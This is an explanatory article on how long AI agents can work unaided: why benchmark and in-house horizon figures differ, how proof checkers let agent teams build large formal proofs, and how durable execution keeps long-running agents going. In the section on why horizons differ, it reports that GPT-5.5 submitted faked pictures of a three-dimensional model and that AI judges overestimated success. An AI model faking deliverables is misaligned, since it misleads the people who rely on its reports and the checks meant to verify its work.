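A curve of METR's type through the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google on its Gemini 4 Argon model, with benchmark results. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam finds that the benchmarks predict horizons 33 times as long for the same OpenAI models and 41 times as long for Google's. These predictions are extrapolations from Epoch's index, not METR estimates, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But METR's finding that recent models can finish a work week's worth of work also implies a large gap.

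### Why the horizons differ

The two kinds of figure more likely disagree because they measure different things than because the benchmark charts are wrong, which is Naam's conclusion. Several factors probably contribute to the difference in what they measure.

Part of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's estimates may refer to its own researchers, who know their code and would finish the same task sooner. If a newcomer needs eight hours for a task that an insider does in two, an agent that can just manage it has an eight-hour horizon based on the newcomer's time and a two-hour horizon based on the insider's. This difference could account for a factor of a few, but hardly for a factor of 33.

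The tasks differ too. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks favour clean, closed tasks because developers want to run them quickly and automatically. A researcher's request can be vague, and part of the work is finding out what they want. The article also cites METR's finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, which would reduce a five-hour horizon to between three and eight minutes. Even within OpenAI's research, results vary widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. 新智元 notes that the time people needed for the freelance projects did not predict what agents found hard. "Horizon" may therefore not be a useful measure there.

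People also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Impossible tasks shorten an agent's horizon most at high success rates. If a tenth of all tasks are impossible whatever their length, and the agent has a constant hazard on the rest, its 50% horizon falls by 15% and its 80% horizon by 47%. If a quarter are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, because it can succeed at no more than 75% of tasks of any given length.

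Finally, the way OpenAI counts success can make its figures too low or too high. A researcher who steps in early out of impatience turns a run that might have succeeded into one that needed help. But OpenAI also used an AI agent to classify the outcomes in its September figures, leaving out the uncertain ones, and AI judges can overestimate success. When the Center for AI Safety used them on freelance projects, they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, according to 新智元. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a three-dimensional model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model itself.

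The trend in OpenAI's figures is also hard to interpret. Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, but The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed too. Researchers may have got better at choosing what to delegate. Better delegation would still be a gain for a company deciding how much supervision its agents need, but it would not show that the agents cope any better when conditions change.

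### Proofs that a computer checks

Agents have also succeeded at much longer tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). By November, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had built such a proof in 30 hours, according to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026).

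The company Axiom Math worked on an even larger proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human-written proof is about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced a computer-checked version in 24 days.

A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. To use one, mathematicians or agents break a large theorem into many smaller statements, called lemmas, and write each in a formal language. If an agent's attempt to prove a lemma contains a mistake, the checker rejects it and usually indicates where. If the checker accepts the proof, other agents can rely on the lemma without reading the proof.

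The checker confines each error to the attempt where it occurred, though it doesn't make agents less likely to err. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each lemma right in a proof with 10,000 lemmas, the chance that the whole proof is correct without a checker is about one in 22,000. With a checker, the agent has to redo about ten lemmas. Even an agent that succeeds on only one attempt in five would finish after about 50,000 attempts, as long as it doesn't keep failing at the same lemma for the same reason. Mistakes add time instead of ruining the result, and the total time grows in proportion to the number of lemmas.

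This is a stronger safeguard than the voting in MAKER, which fails when most samples share a mistake. A checker will accept a single correct proof among a thousand wrong ones. It also catches errors that the agents didn't make. Axiom Math's work exposed mistakes in the published arguments. Most were minor, but an agent copying from the literature would have repeated them.

A checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its authors intended. If someone defines "simple group" wrongly, the agents may prove a valid theorem about something else, so people still have to read the definitions and the final statement, though that is much less work than reading 15,000 pages. A checker also doesn't prevent bad plans. A team can spend days on a false lemma, or prove a hundred lemmas that turn out to be useless.

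These projects are the best evidence so far that agents can stay on course through an enormous number of dependent steps. They provide almost no evidence about external shift, because a lemma proved on the first day is still true on the last. Few other kinds of work can be checked this reliably. Tests can check software, but they cover only the cases someone thought of, and no program could have detected that the agent in Anthropic's office was making a mistake by offering a discount.

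### Saved state, retries and waiting

Most long-running work in business consists of waiting, and the software must still work when the wait ends. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It gets quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. During that time, its process may restart, a call to a supplier may fail, and messages may arrive late, twice or never.

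*Durable execution* is a way of building the harness so that the agent can recover from such failures. The harness records the result of every step that involves the outside world. If the process crashes, the program restarts from the beginning but reads the recorded results of completed steps instead of repeating those steps, so it soon reaches the point where it stopped. For a language-model agent, the record should include the model's decisions. Otherwise the model might choose a different supplier after the restart, and the rest of the record would no longer match that choice.

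The record can't always show whether an action succeeded. Suppose the agent sends an order and the process crashes before it can record that the supplier received it. After the restart, the harness can't determine whether the order went through. Sending it again may create a duplicate, but the supplier may never receive the order if the harness doesn't retry. The usual remedy is to give the order a unique number before the first attempt and use the same number for every retry, so that the supplier's system can recognise duplicates. If the supplier takes orders only by email, the agent would have to ask whether the order arrived.

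Retries also suit some failures better than others. Retrying makes sense after a timeout, since the next call may well get through. If the supplier has discontinued the part, every retry will fail, and the agent needs a new plan.

An agent's record can become outdated even if it was accurate when written. A price quoted at $4 on Monday may have changed by Wednesday. If a price has a 2% chance of changing each day, it will have changed in about 4% of cases after a two-day wait for approval and in about 35% after three weeks. An agent that resumes from its record should therefore treat old observations as records of what was true at the time, and check again whatever its next action depends on. It should also check that the manager's approval still applies. If she approved an order at $4 and the price is now $5, her approval does not cover the order the agent is about to place.

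An agent can also wait too long. Prakash notes that a supplier may never answer, so the agent needs a deadline after which it sends a reminder or tries someone else.

Prakash distinguishes durability from correctness. Durable execution restores whatever the agent had recorded, including errors. If the agent misread a quote for 100 parts as 1,000 before the crash, it will still have 1,000 on record afterwards. Checkpoints have the same weakness. Saving the supplier's original message along with the agent's reading of it helps, because the agent or a person can then find the mistake.
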